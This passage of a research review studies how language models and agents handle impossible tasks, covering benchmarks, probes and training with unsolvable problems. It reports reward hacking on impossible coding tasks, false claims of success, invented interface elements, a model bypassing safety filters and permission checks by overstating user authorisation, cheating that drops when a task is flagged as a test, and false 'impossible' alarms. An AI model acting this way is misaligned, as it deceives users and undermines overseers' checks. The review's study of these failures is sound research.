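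Removing tools comes closest to making a planning problem unsolvable, because it takes away actions that the plan needs. When tools were removed, GPT-5 refused 75% of the requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16%, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

But some of these tasks may have been solvable. In a printed example, the agent has to search for a pizza place on Google Maps without a tool for clicking. It can still type, press keys and use keyboard shortcuts, which may be enough to reach the search box and run the search. A model that planned to do this would have counted as failing to refuse.

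Language models wrote most of the changes meant to make the tasks impossible, and a language model also graded the answers. A classical planner could not check whether the tasks were really impossible, because they have no PDDL description. The rates are therefore less certain than those from the Barcelona study, where a program could check whether a plan existed.

A model's planning ability was a poor predictor of how often it refused impossible tasks. GPT-5 produced correct full plans for 74.5% of the ordinary tasks and GPT-4o for 19.5%, yet they refused tasks with contradictory constraints at almost the same rate.

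Sun and colleagues don't report how often models refused ordinary tasks. The nearest evidence is a test of 300 cases in which one tool had failed but a substitute was available. Each of the twelve models refused to continue in at most 2% of these cases, though they only had to choose one next step. GPT-5 switched to the substitute 76.3% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called the broken tool again in 24.3% of cases.

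### Stopping before the first tool call

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, also removed tools, but chose them systematically. They ran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks from four public benchmarks, recorded the tools each model used when it succeeded, and removed the tools that all the successful runs had used. This produced 1,036 tasks that were meant to be impossible.

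The method doesn't prove that a task is impossible, because three models can all choose the same tool when another would also work. In one case, the researchers removed a dictionary but left a wiki and a search engine that could do the same job. Two people checked a sample of 283 tasks and, after resolving their disagreements, confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were impossible.

The instructions made detection much easier than in o1-preview's Blocksworld test. They told each model to check whether the task was feasible before starting and, if a tool was missing, to reply with "STOP" and the reason. They also ruled out workarounds and answers from the model's own knowledge. The table shows how often five of the nine models continued anyway, and how many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) they used on average:

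| Model | Continued on impossible tasks | Tokens when it stopped | Tokens when it continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

GPT-5.5, the best of the nine, therefore detected 76.5% of the impossible tasks. The real figure may be a little higher, since about one in twenty of the tasks labeled impossible could probably be done. Results also varied by type of task. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines, GPT-5.5 continued on 35.5% of the impossible tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 99.1%.

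Stopping early saved a lot of computation. If GPT-5.5 faced 1,000 impossible tasks and stopped every time, it would use about 1.3 million tokens. At its actual detection rate, it would use about 2.4 million, more than half of them on the 235 tasks where it continued. This is an estimate, because the tasks it recognized as impossible may also have been the shorter ones. It also leaves out the cost of real actions, such as buying a ticket.

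Models that continued did not always take actions, though. Cheng and colleagues read 100 cases in which a model had apparently completed an impossible task. In 91 of them, the model gave a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that models had memorized answers from the public benchmarks.

It is unclear how often such answers were correct. Cheng and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 correctly completed 223 impossible tasks, but 223 is also the total number on which it continued. The count probably includes wrong answers, because if all 223 runs had succeeded, there would have been no failed runs from which to calculate the 6,000 tokens.

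The study doesn't report false alarms either, so some of GPT-5.5's advantage could come from stopping too readily. GPT-5.5 completed 51.1% of the original tasks, compared with 59.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but ordinary mistakes could also explain that difference.

Turning on reasoning had mixed effects on whether Qwen3.5 models continued with impossible tasks. The share of these tasks on which they continued fell by 14.6 percentage points for each of two medium-sized models, but rose from 40.0% to 44.7% for the largest. With reasoning on, the largest model tended to suggest outside services the user could try, whereas with reasoning off it more often just reported that it had no suitable tool.

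Separating planning from acting made the biggest difference. Cheng and colleagues paired a planner, which listed the steps and the abilities they required, with an executor that called the tools. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of impossible tasks when it worked alone, but when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B, the pair continued on only 2.6%. Changing the planner affected the results much more than changing the executor.

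This suggests that listing what a task needs before acting can expose a missing tool. But Cheng and colleagues never ran the pairs on solvable tasks. To estimate a combined score, they used the success rate of the executor working alone. The pairs' high detection rate may therefore come with many false alarms on solvable tasks.

### Invented buttons and assumed success

An agent that doesn't stop may also act as if something it needs were there when it isn't. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such cases by freezing an agent's situation just before a critical decision. They gave each model the same instructions, history and view of the screen and asked for the next action, so that they could compare models on the same decision.

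One group of frozen situations had goals that the environment could not satisfy, such as filling in a field that did not exist. A model could report the problem, keep exploring without inventing anything, or hallucinate, for instance by clicking a button that was not on the screen. Zhang and colleagues gave full marks for reporting the problem, half marks for exploring and none for hallucinating. The last two columns below follow from their average marks and hallucination rates:

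| Model | Hallucinated | Kept exploring | Reported the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 41% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 35% | 24% | 41% |

Most of these models seldom reported that the goal was impossible, even when they did not invent anything. DeepSeek's reasoning model reported this about four times as often as its ordinary chat model, but the comparison is incomplete because some situations were too long for either model to read.

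Another group of situations tested whether agents noticed that an earlier action had failed. In one, an agent had to message two colleagues about their passwords. It wrote to Mike Chen and then tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the command was faulty and the screen still showed the chat with Mike. The agent assumed the switch had worked and sent Mark's message to Mike. That task was possible, but the same mistake on an impossible one would lead an agent to report success after failing. Hallucination rates in this group ranged from about 21% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 56% for two Llama models.

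These rates don't show how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers selected situations that were likely to cause them. The grading was also imperfect, since OpenAI's o4-mini judged the answers and agreed with human graders only 75.6% of the time in a sample of 160. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current agents may do considerably better.

### Impossible tasks in developers' own tests

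AI companies also test agents on impossible tasks before they release a model, mainly to find out whether the model will reward hack, which means getting credit for a task without doing it. For example, a model might write code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. Impossible tasks are useful for measuring this because a model that appears to succeed must have taken a shortcut.

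Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, describes the model as at times "overly agentic" when it writes code or operates a computer. It sometimes took risky actions without first asking the user for permission. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, compares this model with its successor Claude Mythos Preview on impossible tasks:

| Impossible task | Instruction against hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
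|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer | No | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Operating a computer | Yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The percentages are hacking rates, so lower is better. Mythos Preview hacked less often in every row, but without the instruction it still hacked more than a third of the impossible coding problems. For Opus 4.6, the instruction appeared to increase hacking on computer-use tasks, but the summary doesn't give the number of tasks, and a difference of that size could be chance.

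A model that doesn't hack an impossible task may have reported that the task was impossible, or it may have submitted an honest attempt that failed. The hacking rate therefore doesn't measure how often a model fails to detect impossible tasks, and Mythos Preview's detection rate on the coding problems could be well below 62.5%.

Newer models seem to make fewer false claims of success. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, described Mythos 5.1 as less likely than previous models to invent inputs, ignore explicit constraints, or falsely claim to have completed a task.

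However, Mythos 5.1 did not always stop at an obstacle. Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company and found rare cases in which it worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In some very rare cases, it launched other agents with their permission checks turned off. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal.

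A small outside test in November 2026 shows how easy it is to overlook false claims. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tasks that were not necessarily impossible but offered an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. At first, even that 10% looked like a grading error, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. But the numbers in those descriptions differed from the ones in its code, and the differences affected what the solution did.

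In one of these tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of its attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, whose rates were 57% and 53%. The comparison covers only one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If the effect is general, a model that recognizes a test may stop honestly more often during the test than in ordinary use.

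## Why do models answer when there is no answer?

An agent that cheats on an impossible task may have recognized that the task cannot be done honestly, while a model that writes an invalid plan may not have noticed anything wrong. Both failures count as missed detections, but they probably need different fixes.

There are four main explanations for why models miss unsolvable problems. A model may look for a solution without trying to prove that none exists. It may change the problem into one it can solve. It may notice the flaw and answer anyway. Its training may have rewarded only answers. Several of these explanations could apply to the same model. Most of the evidence comes from logic, graphs and mathematics rather than planning.

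### Looking for a solution instead of a proof

The formula with clauses "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B" can be checked in two ways. One is to pick values for A and B and test the clauses. Making both true violates the last clause, which rules out one of the four combinations. The other is to split the problem into cases. If A is true, the third clause requires B to be true and the fourth requires it to be false. If A is false, the first two clauses conflict in the same way. Each case rules out half of all combinations at once, so the formula is unsatisfiable (UNSAT). With 25 variables there are about 34 million combinations, too many to check one at a time.

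In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) looked for these two approaches in the written reasoning of two reasoning models (Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B) and three non-reasoning models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and OLMo2-13B). A program sorted each sentence by its function, such as checking a clause, searching for a contradiction or moving towards the answer "SAT".

The Qwen3 models solved nearly all the UNSAT formulas. The other three models often claimed that an UNSAT formula was SAT. Llama3-70B did so in 80% of its answers, and it was correct on 15.9% of UNSAT formulas and 52.6% of SAT ones. The wrong "SAT" answers contained less searching for contradictions and more checking of individual assignments than the correct UNSAT answers did. Telling Llama3-70B that its reasoning should look careful made the false claims more common.

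These patterns distinguished wrong answers from right ones fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores were about 0.80 for both Llama models and 0.91 for OLMo2, even without the features tied directly to the final answer. But when Sourav and Balwani used only the sentences before the answer, the scores fell to 0.51–0.57. Much of the difference may come from how a model justifies its answer rather than from the search that led to it.

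The researchers also tried to correct Llama3-70B's mistakes. A general request to try again hardly helped. A second prompt told the model to split the formula into cases, work out the consequences and look for contradictions:

| Prompt | Accuracy on UNSAT formulas | Wrong "SAT" answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.3% | |
| Try again | 10.0% | 6 of 52 |
| Search for a proof | 85.0% | 44 of 52 |

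The improvement is large, but the successful prompt also included a hint that the formula might be UNSAT and an instruction to try to prove it. All the formulas in this test were UNSAT, so a model that always answered UNSAT would have scored 100%. Llama3-70B probably did more than that, because the share of its sentences spent searching for contradictions rose from 6.6% to 11.0%. Without the same test on SAT formulas, we can't tell how often the prompt would lead a model to call a SAT formula UNSAT.

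The evidence for this explanation is therefore strongest for models without reasoning training. It might still apply to reasoning models when they find an apparent solution before the contradiction. Gemini 3 Pro may have failed to recognize contradictory competition problems for this reason, but no one has examined its reasoning on them to check.

### Changing the problem

A model can also reason correctly about the wrong problem. Heyman and Zylberberg found in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (May 2025) that reasoning models did this on graph coloring, where the task is to color the points of a network so that no two points joined by a line, called an edge, have the same color.

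The main test had 500 graphs with eight points and four available colors. Of these, 306 had a valid coloring. Each model received every graph five times as a mathematics problem and five times as a story about friends who refuse to wear the same color shirt. The prompt listed all the edges and told the model to write "Impossible" if there was no valid coloring.

Most of the mistakes were false alarms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on more than 10% of the colorable graphs in the mathematical version and more than 20% in the story version. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort, made no mistakes in 2,500 attempts at the mathematical version and two in 2,500 at the story version.

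When Heyman and Zylberberg read the models' reasoning and explanations, they found that the models had invented edges not listed in the prompt. In many false alarms, the graph would have been impossible to color if the invented edges had existed. This was true of 33 of DeepSeek R1's 39 false alarms in the mathematical version and 15 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16 in the story version. At the other extreme, it was true of only 17 of Grok 3 Mini's 143 false alarms at low effort, so most of those must have had other causes.

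Written reasoning does not always show how a model reached its answer, so the researchers also tested the explanation without relying on that reasoning. The edge that models most often invented was the one between the last two points in the list. The researchers built 400 colorable graphs that lacked this edge and would become impossible to color if someone added it. Almost all the models made more mistakes on these graphs than on other colorable graphs with similar numbers of edges, which is good evidence that the invented edges caused false alarms.

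Invented edges cannot explain missed detections, however. An extra edge adds a restriction, so a graph that is impossible to color stays impossible. The model's answer would still be right, although its proof might depend on an edge that does not exist. A model would have to forget an edge to miss an impossible graph for a similar reason. Heyman and Zylberberg did not look for forgotten edges, which are harder to spot in a text, but they suspect that models forget edges much less often than they invent them.

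In planning, the effect of a change depends on whether it makes the problem harder or easier:

| Change to the problem | Possible effect if a plan exists | Possible effect if no plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a restriction, such as a precondition that the rules do not contain | False alarm | Correct verdict with a faulty proof |
| Removes a restriction, such as part of the goal | Invalid plan | Missed detection |
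| Adds something useful, such as a tool or a second truck | Invalid plan | Missed detection |

Earlier sections described cases of the last two kinds, such as o1-preview loosening goal conditions and agents inventing buttons. Models therefore sometimes change an impossible task into a possible one, but there is no good estimate of how many missed detections in planning happen this way.

### Noticing the flaw and answering anyway

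Some models appear to detect that a question has no answer but answer it anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (August 2025) studied this in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, using five small reasoning models and a set of faulty mathematics problems. One problem involved evaluating an expression that contained the undefined symbol ⊗. Others had unrealistic conditions or contained no question.

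The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" and give a reason if a question lacked information or was unsolvable. The responses to 284 such questions fell into three groups:

| Model | Replied "I don't know" or explained the flaw | Invented an answer | Reached no conclusion within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
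| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 36.9% | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% |

The last column shows that in many failures the models reasoned until they had used 10,000 tokens, rather than giving a confident wrong answer. They sometimes kept returning to the same missing definition.

To find out whether the models had noticed the flaws, Liu and colleagues interrupted their reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer. The model could correctly reply "I don't know" in more than half of the cases where it had originally reached no conclusion, and in a smaller but notable share of the cases where it had invented an answer. Since a model might produce that phrase by chance, the researchers also asked it to explain why the question was unanswerable, and the explanations were often correct. But this request revealed that the question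 had a flaw, so a model that explained the flaw correctly may have found it only after being told to look for one.

The internal test avoids that problem. As a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions using these numbers. The probe's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% for most models by the end. The activations therefore contained information about the flaw that was often missing from the answers.

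The researchers then intervened when the probe indicated that a question was probably unanswerable. They cut the reasoning short and inserted an instruction not to make assumptions and to answer "I don't know" if anything was missing. Qwen3-14B's rate of correct replies rose from 54.2% to 78.2%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 66.6% to 65.0%. When they cut the reasoning short without the instruction, Qwen3-8B reached a conclusion more often, but its share of invented answers rose from 16.6% to 30.3%.

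Most of these questions lack information, so they are underspecified rather than unsolvable. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied questions closer to this report's definition of unsolvable. One asks for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined because it requires division by zero. Another asks for the result of a line of Python code that produces an error because it applies a text operation to a number. Some models answered "0" to the first and "True" to the second.

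Du and Hu examined 11 models, with between 1.7 billion and 70 billion parameters, before the models began writing their answers. In each model, they found a direction in the activations that separated possible from impossible questions. A randomly chosen impossible question scores higher along this direction than a randomly chosen possible one about 94% of the time. The signal was also present in six models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so it does not depend on that later training.

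Earlier research identified a direction in models' activations that controls whether they refuse harmful requests. The impossibility direction is almost unrelated to it, with a similarity of 0.087 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Du and Hu conclude that the models have the relevant information, but that their mechanism for refusing harmful requests is not set up to respond to that information. Models may have other ways of declining to answer, which these measurements would miss.

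To test whether the signal in the activations affects what the model writes or is only a by-product, the researchers strengthened or weakened it while the models were answering. In Mistral-7B, strengthening it made the model treat more possible questions as invalid, by 33 to 35 percentage points compared with a random change of the same size. Weakening it made the model overlook real impossibilities more often, by 38 to 44 points. Across four models, two subjects and both directions of change, ten of the 16 tests produced an effect of at least 30 points. In most of the others, a change strong enough to have an effect also made much of the output degenerate.

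These results may not hold for reasoning models or for planning. Du and Hu leave models with explicit reasoning training to future work, and their impossible questions each break a single rule visible in the prompt. A Blocksworld goal with *a* on *b* and *b* on *a* might produce a similar signal. A delivery problem that takes a long search to settle is different, because a model can do only limited computation before its first word.

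### Training that rewards answers

Reasoning training often gives a model one point if its final answer matches the known solution and zero otherwise. If every training problem has a solution, a guess that is right one time in twenty earns 0.05 points on average, while "this problem has no answer" always earns zero. Training then favors even a poor guess over saying that a problem has no answer.

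*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how models respond to more than 35,000 questions that they should not answer definitively. For example, a question about how much medicine to give a dog states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. A model abstains if it points out the problem, expresses uncertainty or declines to give a definite answer.

The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. After reasoning training, the models abstained 24% less often on average. The drop also appeared on mathematics and science questions, where most of the unanswerable versions lacked necessary information. The models often invented it and continued. Their accuracy on answerable questions improved, as intended.

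Giving models more time to reason did not reliably make them abstain more often either. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the reasoning limit for the model s1.1 from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one set of mathematics questions and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed. The written reasoning expressed uncertainty more often than the final answers did, which is consistent with the evidence that models sometimes notice a flaw without reporting it.

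It is less clear that the reward itself caused the decline. Both reasoning models in the main comparison had learned from examples of written reasoning, not directly from rewards for correct answers. Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training, provides more direct evidence. Abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. But for questions with missing context, it had already dropped sharply in an earlier stage, when the model learned from example responses. The researchers suspect that those examples included too few such questions. Rewards are probably part of the explanation, and other researchers have since tested their role by adding unsolvable problems to the training.

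A simpler remedy is to use the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, to describe when it should not answer. This made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, without making them much more likely to abstain when they shouldn't. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness, but the improvement shows that some failures depend on what the instructions encourage. The Blocksworld prompt given to o1-preview may have encouraged it to answer.

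Coding agents show a related pattern. In experiments from 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, but one test wrongly required the function to classify 7 as not prime. The model usually identified this as a bug in the test, but sometimes still wrote code that gave the wrong answer for 7. It did this more than ten times as often when failing one test meant losing the whole score as when it could earn partial credit. In one version of the task, letting the model ask the user a question reduced this behavior from 12.2% of attempts to 0.4%.

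Agents also misreported their work without any visible plan to deceive. When the same model could not take a screenshot a user had requested, it sometimes made a substitute image, and in 22 of 175 attempts it did not disclose this. The reasoning before such reports often contained little more than a decision to summarize the work. Training that rewards reports that sound successful could produce this habit, but the experiments do not establish the cause.

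### Missing information and contradictions

The decline in AbstentionBench seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 detected far more unsatisfiable logical formulas than models without reasoning training. A plausible explanation is that reasoning training hurts performance when information is missing but helps when a search can expose a contradiction.

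The three-block problem shows why this might happen. If the description leaves out where C sits, a model can assume that C is on A and write a plan that works under that assumption. Rechecking the plan will not reveal a mistake, because nothing in the problem contradicts the assumption. With the cyclic goal, by contrast, every attempt to complete the tower fails, so a model that works on the problem longer has more chances to notice the conflict.

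The graph-coloring results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning training makes models produce a solution whether or not one exists. The models in that study all had reasoning training, and the prompt allowed them to answer "Impossible". They called colorable graphs impossible more often than they claimed to have colored an uncolorable one.

But the evidence for this resolution is stronger for missing information than for logical formulas. Kirichenko and colleagues tested missing information by comparing models with and without reasoning training that were otherwise closely matched. The comparisons on logical formulas are mostly between models from different developers, such as Qwen3 and Llama3, which differ in much more than reasoning training. When Cheng and colleagues turned reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3.5 models, reasoning helped two of them recognize that a tool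 was missing but made the largest one slightly worse at this.

The prompts differed too. A question about a formula asks for one of two verdicts, so "UNSAT" is as natural a response as "SAT". Most questions in AbstentionBench ask for a specific answer, so a model has to reject the question to abstain. This difference could explain some of the apparent effect of reasoning training. Even with explicit permission to abstain, however, the models that Liu and colleagues tested missed many faulty questions.

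Gemini 3 Pro is a strong reasoning model, but it missed most contradictory competition mathematics problems. In these problems, the contradiction may appear only after a model has found the original answer. Reasoning training may therefore help mainly when a model runs into the contradiction while solving the problem, and much less when it has to go back and check an extra condition after finding an answer.

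A fair test would use the same model before and after reasoning training. It could include a solvable planning problem and two variants of it, one with a fact missing from the initial state and one with a contradictory goal. All three would use the same prompt, which would allow the model to ask for information or state that no plan exists. If the proposed resolution is right, training should reduce correct responses to the variant with the missing fact and increase correct responses to the one with the contradictory goal. None of the studies described here ran this experiment.

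### The same tests on planning problems

The experiments on formulas, graphs and mathematics do not establish why models fail on unsolvable *planning* problems. Outsiders could not read o1-preview's full reasoning because OpenAI did not reveal it. With open-weight reasoning models, researchers could check whether a model that fails to notice a cyclic goal ever tries to show that the two conditions conflict, or only tries one sequence of moves after another.

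Planning is also useful for studying invented facts because a validator can track exactly what is true after each step. Researchers could compare its record with the model's description of the state and find the first difference. They could then correct that mistake and let the model continue. If the model now recognized that no plan exists, the false fact probably caused the original error. If it still returned a plan, they would have to look for another cause.

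Probes could help separate failures of recognition from failures of reporting if researchers apply them throughout the reasoning, not only before it begins. If every unsolvable Blocksworld problem in the training set had one more goal condition than the solvable ones, as in the o1-preview test, a probe could score well just by detecting longer goals. Pairs of problems with equally long goals, one contradictory and one achievable, would rule this out.

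## Can models be trained to report that no solution exists?

If rewarding models only for answers teaches them to answer everything, an obvious remedy is to add unsolvable problems to the training and reward models for detecting them. Peng and colleagues did this with UnsolvableRL, the training method they published alongside UnsolvableQA. They trained small models on 348 solvable and 289 unsolvable problems from the same four kinds of puzzle and from older competition mathematics.

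### How UnsolvableRL scores a response

UnsolvableRL builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes 12 responses to each problem, and a program scores them. The algorithm then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

| Response | Score if solvable | Score if unsolvable |
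|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 1 | Cannot occur |
| Wrong solution | 0 | 0 |
| "Unsolvable" | −0.5 | 1 |
| "Beyond my capabilities" | λ(τ − β) | λ(τ − β) |

In the last row, β is the share of the group's responses that are correct, τ is a threshold and λ is a scaling factor. The model earns a positive score for admitting that it can't solve a problem only when its success rate on that problem is below τ. Peng and colleagues raised τ steadily from 0.4 towards 1 during training. If τ had stayed at 0.4, the model would have lost points for such an admission on any problem it solved in more than 40% of its attempts, and there would have been more of these problems as it improved.

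The size of each adjustment depends on A = (R − μ)/σ, where R is the response's score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose that early in training, 12 responses to a solvable problem include two correct solutions, seven wrong ones, two false alarms and one admission of defeat. Then β is 2/12, or about 0.17. With τ at 0.4 and λ set to 1 for simplicity, the admission scores 0.23. The mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation 0.45, which gives:

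| Response | Number | Score | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 2 | 1 | +1.99 |
| "Beyond my capabilities" | 1 | 0.23 | +0.29 |
| Wrong solution | 7 | 0 | −0.23 |
| "Unsolvable" | 2 | −0.5 | −1.34 |

The update makes correct solutions much more likely and false alarms much less likely. It discourages wrong solutions only slightly.

### A policy that always answers "unsolvable"

The penalty for false alarms is meant to stop a model from calling everything unsolvable. Peng and colleagues consider a weak model that solves only 10% of the solvable problems it attempts. Without a penalty, it should attempt a problem only if it is more than 91% sure that a solution exists. The penalty of 0.5 lowers that threshold to 62.5%.

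The penalty helps, but a model can still get a positive score by always answering "unsolvable". On the training set, this lazy policy averages 0.45 points per problem without the penalty and 0.18 with it. A model that attempts every problem and solves 10% of the solvable ones averages only 0.05. It would have to solve about a third of them to match the lazy policy's 0.18.

The penalty also works only if the model still attempts a solution sometimes. Suppose 11 of 12 responses to a solvable problem are false alarms and the other is a wrong solution. Without the penalty, all 12 score zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. With it, the wrong solution scores far above the average (A = +3.3), and the algorithm encourages further attempts. But if all 12 responses are false alarms, they all score −0.5, so A is zero for every response and the penalty has no effect.

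### Results on familiar and unfamiliar puzzles

The table gives the percentage of solvable problems solved and the detection rate, averaged over UnsolvableQA's seven test sets:

| Model | Solved, before | Solved, after | Detected, before | Detected, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.4 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.0 | 25.5 | 41.7 | 76.4 |
| Llama3-8B-Distill | 15.9 | 51.3 | 34.6 | 58.9 |

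After training, Qwen3-4B, which has only four billion parameters, had a slightly higher detection rate than Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek-V3.2. But it had an advantage, because the same programs generated its training and test puzzles.

The trained model's improvement is real, though. It detected 87.5% of the unsolvable problems and failed on 30.6% of the solvable ones, so its false-alarm rate is at most 30.6%. It also got better at solving problems, so the improvement did not come simply from declaring more of them unsolvable.

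The results for Qwen3-1.7B are much less convincing. It failed on 74.5% of the solvable problems and detected 76.4% of the unsolvable ones, so it might have been labeling about three-quarters of all problems unsolvable, whether or not they were. It detected 95.2% of the blocked easy mazes but never solved an open one, before or after training. A model that labeled nearly every maze unsolvable would get the same result.

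Peng and colleagues also tested two kinds of puzzle that were absent from the training:

| Model | Puzzle | Solved, before → after | Detected, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Eight-tile sliding puzzle | 21.6 → 26.4 | 0.0 → 15.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Zebra puzzle | 2.0 → 8.8 | 69.0 → 87.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Eight-tile sliding puzzle | 0.8 → 1.2 | 0.0 → 1.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Zebra puzzle | 9.0 → 5.3 | 36.0 → 47.3 |

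The results hardly support their interpretation of these gains as successful transfer. The larger model still missed more than five in six of the unsolvable sliding puzzles, although the odd-or-even count would identify all of them. It detected 87% of the contradictory zebra puzzles but solved less than 9% of the others. Without knowing how often it called solvable puzzles unsolvable, we can't tell whether it recognized contradictions or had become more likely to answer "unsolvable" to any unfamiliar puzzle.

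### Removing the unsolvable problems or the penalty

To separate the effects of the data and the penalty, Peng and colleagues trained further versions for 120 steps instead of 320. Each cell gives the percentage solved, then the detection rate:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 43.4 / 38.8 | 23.0 / 41.7 |
| Solvable problems only, no penalty | 57.7 / 62.6 | 22.2 / 68.8 |
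| Solvable problems only, with penalty | 65.2 / 44.4 | 26.5 / 4.2 |
| Both kinds of problem, no penalty | 60.6 / 84.8 | 21.6 / 85.0 |
| Both kinds of problem, with penalty | 62.6 / 81.5 | 24.2 / 74.2 |

Unsolvable training problems raised detection by 16 to 22 points when there was no penalty, and by more when there was one. Peng and colleagues conclude that models cannot learn detection without them, but in their own results, detection rose by more than 20 points in both Qwen models after training on solvable problems alone. On Game24, Qwen3-4B went from 17% to 92%. Perhaps it had become better at working through the possible combinations, and so noticed more often when none were left. The results for Llama3-8B-Distill fit the conclusion better, since the same training cut its detection rate from 34.6% to 4.1%.

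The penalty lowered detection when the training data contained no unsolvable problems. In such training, an answer of "unsolvable" is always a false alarm and loses half a point, while a wrong solution loses nothing, so the best policy is never to answer "unsolvable". Qwen3-1.7B came close to that policy, detecting 4.2% of unsolvable problems. Qwen3-4B's detection rate was 18 percentage points lower than after training without the penalty, but still slightly higher than before any training. Peng and colleagues call this effect "capability collapse", a term that fits the smaller model much better than the larger one.

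When the training included both kinds of problem, the penalty mattered less. It lowered Qwen3-4B's detection by about three points and raised its accuracy on solvable problems by two, which is a small difference for single training runs. Without the penalty, neither model began calling every problem unsolvable. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 in a short test had a similar effect, lowering detection from 75.8% to 69.4% and raising accuracy on solvable problems by less than a point.

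The moving threshold also made little difference. With τ fixed at 0.4, fully trained Qwen3-4B solved 66.1% of solvable problems and detected 90.6% of unsolvable ones, averaging almost the same as with the full method. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the unsolvable examples.

### Mixing in faulty mathematics problems

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) had already run a larger experiment on reward training in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to turn competition problems into unanswerable ones, creating the Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) dataset. Liu and colleagues took the faulty problems on which they interrupted models' reasoning from SUM.

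Song and colleagues told o3-mini to damage a problem in one of five ways: delete key information, make it ambiguous, add unrealistic conditions, refer to something that isn't there, or remove the question. In one example, students must find which number someone erased from a list of consecutive integers starting at 1. The damaged version omits the starting number, so many answers fit. Only the unrealistic conditions resemble the contradictions in an unsolvable planning problem.

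The researchers trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems, either unchanged or with 10% replaced by unanswerable versions. Models earned one point for correctly answering an answerable problem or for responding "I don't know" to an unanswerable one. Every other response earned zero, so refusing an answerable problem scored the same as answering it incorrectly.

Ordinary training, without the damaged problems, reduced refusals in every model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a separate set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The next table compares the two kinds of training. GSM8K is a set of answerable school mathematics problems.

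| Model | SUM refusals, ordinary training | SUM refusals, 10% mixture | GSM8K accuracy, ordinary training | GSM8K accuracy, 10% mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 83% | 79% |
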